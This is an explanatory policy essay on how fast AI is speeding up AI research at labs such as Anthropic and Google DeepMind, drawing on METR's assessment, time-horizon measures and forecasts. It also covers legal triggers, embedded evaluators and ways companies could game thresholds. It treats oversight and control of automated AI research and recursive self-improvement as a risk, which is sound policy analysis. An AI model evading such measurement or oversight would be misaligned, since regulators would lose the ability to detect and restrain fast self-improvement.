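Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

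The two reports are compatible because Anthropic's figure measures how much of the work AI does, while Google's conclusion is about how fast the models improve. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research labour would be 1.35 times as productive. On Cotra's assumptions, that would speed up overall AI progress by only about 10%, which would be hard to notice in an index. The true effect at Anthropic is probably larger, because AI also helps people with the other 74%. The companies may also differ in how much they have automated, and one reports a share of research work while the other reports a share of code changes.

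In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). This seems harder to reconcile with a steady trend in the index, but AI could contribute a lot without changing the trend, since research tends to get harder. If progress would have slowed by 30% without AI, and AI made it 43% faster than that slower rate, the index would rise at its old rate and AI would account for nearly a third of the progress. The interview also came later than the report, and executives have commercial reasons to describe their technology as powerful.

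The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them.

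The published part of the evidence is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores on this index have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to such tests less than its competitors do.

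METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the present acceleration. An index alone could not establish this, because scores can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on the public version of the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, when AI did far less of the research than it does now. Epoch AI links that change to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

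METR had stronger reasons for its conclusion, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Outsiders would also have had trouble detecting the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the scores of released models alone are compatible with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The sustained acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

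### METR's time horizons

The most widely quoted public measure of progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. Models fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%.

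By this measure, Anthropic's models progressed from tasks of about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. These figures imply that task length doubled about every 3.2 months. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at four months, so the estimate depends on which models and dates one includes.

A model that fails half the time still needs someone to check its work. In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues estimated that the best model could complete tasks up to 1 hour and 10 minutes long 80% of the time. The tasks are also tidier than real research, which has vague goals, takes longer and requires people to coordinate several projects. A long time horizon is therefore better evidence that AI could soon automate research than that a company has already done so.

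METR is also running out of long enough tasks. It found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the spring of 2026, could complete tasks that take people at least 16 hours, about the longest the test could measure. To extend the test to month-long tasks, METR would have to pay experts for months of work to find out how long the tasks take people. At recent rates, models would go from 16 hours to a working month in about a year. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

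### The record of forecasts

If measurements arrive late, a regulator might rely on forecasts instead. Vinge's 1993 forecast of 2005 to 2030 has held up so far, and recent progress makes it look much more plausible than it did for most of the time since. But the forecast spans 25 years, so a government that prepared for 2005 would have been at least two decades early, and one that prepared for 2030 might be too late.

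Specialists with far more data have struggled to forecast even the next year or two. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the contributors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the contributor with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. The forecasts changed mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

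These revisions show that the forecasters were willing to change their minds, and that their forecasts depended heavily on information that companies held. The new forecast may be wrong too. Analysts can reach different dates from the same published figures. The share of work that Anthropic's AI does with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. If it kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 90% in September 2027. If it followed the S-shaped curve common in the spread of new technologies, it would reach 90% around January 2027. Even at 90%, the most important bottleneck might remain. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that by mid-2028 AI will automate research projects that last months.

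How accurate a forecast must be depends on the rule, and a pause with a fixed starting date needs a very accurate one. Suppose forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years. A one-year pause centred on the predicted date would include the start of the explosion only about 20% of the time, and a two-year pause 38%. To include it 95% of the time, the pause would have to last almost eight years.

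A waiting period can begin years early with little harm, because it has little effect until progress speeds up. If a rule takes effect only when a measurement reaches a certain level, lawmakers don't have to forecast when that will happen. But they must finish writing the rule before then, so they need to know roughly how soon the explosion might come.

### What makes a trigger work

A trigger is a measurement, fixed in advance, that brings a restriction into force. To work, it needs a threshold, a response that officials have already written and tested, and someone with a legal duty to act. For example, a law might require companies to stop using their newest models for AI research within two weeks if an outside evaluator finds that the rate of progress has exceeded 1.5 times its earlier level.

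Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety rules, includes a threshold of this kind. Cotra explains that the company crosses it if capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document, where its central estimate was just below 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97.

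In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, concluded from the findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. The measurement, an estimate of 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, cannot settle the dispute. A legal trigger would therefore have to specify in advance which index to use, which period to compare it with, and whether to act on the central estimate or the upper end of the interval.

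Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met its threshold. A regulator could take over that decision, but would still need thresholds for the other measures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic publishes figures on productivity, AI's role in development and human oversight, but does not propose levels at which those figures would trigger limits.

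The law could also determine what happens if officials hesitate because they doubt the measurement. If a restriction needs an official's approval, nothing happens, but if it takes effect automatically unless an official cancels it, development slows temporarily. The automatic restriction is safer when progress is fast, though it makes false alarms more harmful.

### From detection to enforcement

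Each doubling of software quality in the growth model's worked example is quicker than the last, so a regulator has less and less time to respond. The pace at which progress is running when a restriction takes effect is

1 / (1/m − d/19)

Here m is the pace that triggers the restriction, as a multiple of the pace at full automation, and d is the number of months between reaching the trigger and enforcing the restriction. The 19 is the number of months until growth in the model would become infinite.

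For example, progress reaches twice its initial pace after about nine and a half months. Suppose evaluators need three months to confirm this, officials one month to decide, and companies another month to comply. By then, the pace is about 4.2 times the initial one, and software has become nearly seven times as good since the pace doubled.

| Pace that triggers the restriction | Pace if enforcement takes 1.5 months | Pace if it takes 5 months | Pace if it takes 9 months |
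|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 2.5 times | 5.2 times |
| 2 times | 2.4 times | 4.2 times | more than 10 times |
| 3 times | 3.9 times | more than 10 times | more than 10 times |

Measurement could take up most of this time. METR published its assessment 12 weeks after its staff started work at Anthropic, whereas the US government had two of the company's models withdrawn within hours or days of its June order. A total of six weeks might be possible if an evaluator were already inside the company and received new figures every month. Nine months would be optimistic if officials still had to write the rule after the warning.

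Regulators may have more time than the table suggests. The growth model leaves out the months that training runs take, and progress can speed up before full automation, which would give regulators early warning. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic is one such warning.

A lower threshold gives more time but causes more false alarms. A trigger set at 1.5 times the previous pace of the public index would have gone off in 2024, when new training methods sped up progress. That alarm would have been false for a rule meant to catch AI systems improving themselves, but correct for a rule meant to keep progress slow enough for society to follow, because the cause doesn't matter for that purpose.

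Lawmakers could use two thresholds to limit the harm from mistakes. At 1.5 times the earlier pace, companies would have to report more often and give evaluators more access. At twice the earlier pace, a limit on research would take effect. The first step would burden companies little enough to make many false alarms tolerable, and it would shorten the time needed to confirm that the second threshold had been reached.

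### Reporting laws and evaluators inside companies

Governments do not yet receive the data needed for such a trigger. Chan and colleagues examined reporting rules, including California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They found that the rules either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify which indicators companies must report. The California law, for instance, requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, but a company can comply without revealing how much of its research is done by AI or how fast its models are improving.

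Companies worry that some of this information would help competitors. Data on how they divide their compute, for example, could reveal their research strategy. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps published only as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide one company's large lead, so the regulator would still need each company's figures.

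Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which would go further than written reports. The evaluators would check safety commitments, report incidents and assess training methods as well as finished models. Amodei cites as a precedent bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the institutions they oversee. Chan and colleagues add the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors.

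METR's work at Anthropic is an early test of giving outside evaluators access to an AI company. The access let METR make a much better estimate than it could have made without it, and METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. But METR was there with Anthropic's consent, and Anthropic could decide what the public saw. A bank cannot send its supervisors away or edit their findings. A law could give AI evaluators the same independence by guaranteeing access and requiring them to send unredacted findings to the regulator.

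Evaluators can also become too close to the company they evaluate, especially if they hope to work there later or need its goodwill to do their job. A regulator could rotate them and pay them from a levy on the whole industry. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data.

### How companies could game a threshold

Companies have a reason to manipulate any measurement that can trigger a restriction. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that companies may understate automation because they fear government intervention. Companies may also overstate it to impress investors, so a regulator correcting for the bias cannot assume it always runs in one direction.

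The share of autonomous work would be especially easy to manipulate. If a company had an employee click to approve each task, the work would no longer count as autonomous, even if the employee never read the work. The company could also hold down its score on a capability index by tuning its models less to the index's tests, or by delaying tests of its best internal model until the next reporting period.

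Embedded evaluators could look for such tricks in the original records. They could measure how long employees spend on each approval and how often they reject the AI's work. They could also run hidden tests on internal models on dates the company does not know in advance.

Combining measures helps because a trick that improves one figure may leave others unchanged. If employees approved AI work as a formality, the reported share of autonomous work would fall, but the compute used to run automated researchers would not. To hide that compute, the company would have to falsify its data-centre records and perhaps its accounts. More employees would notice this, and the company could be prosecuted for fraud.
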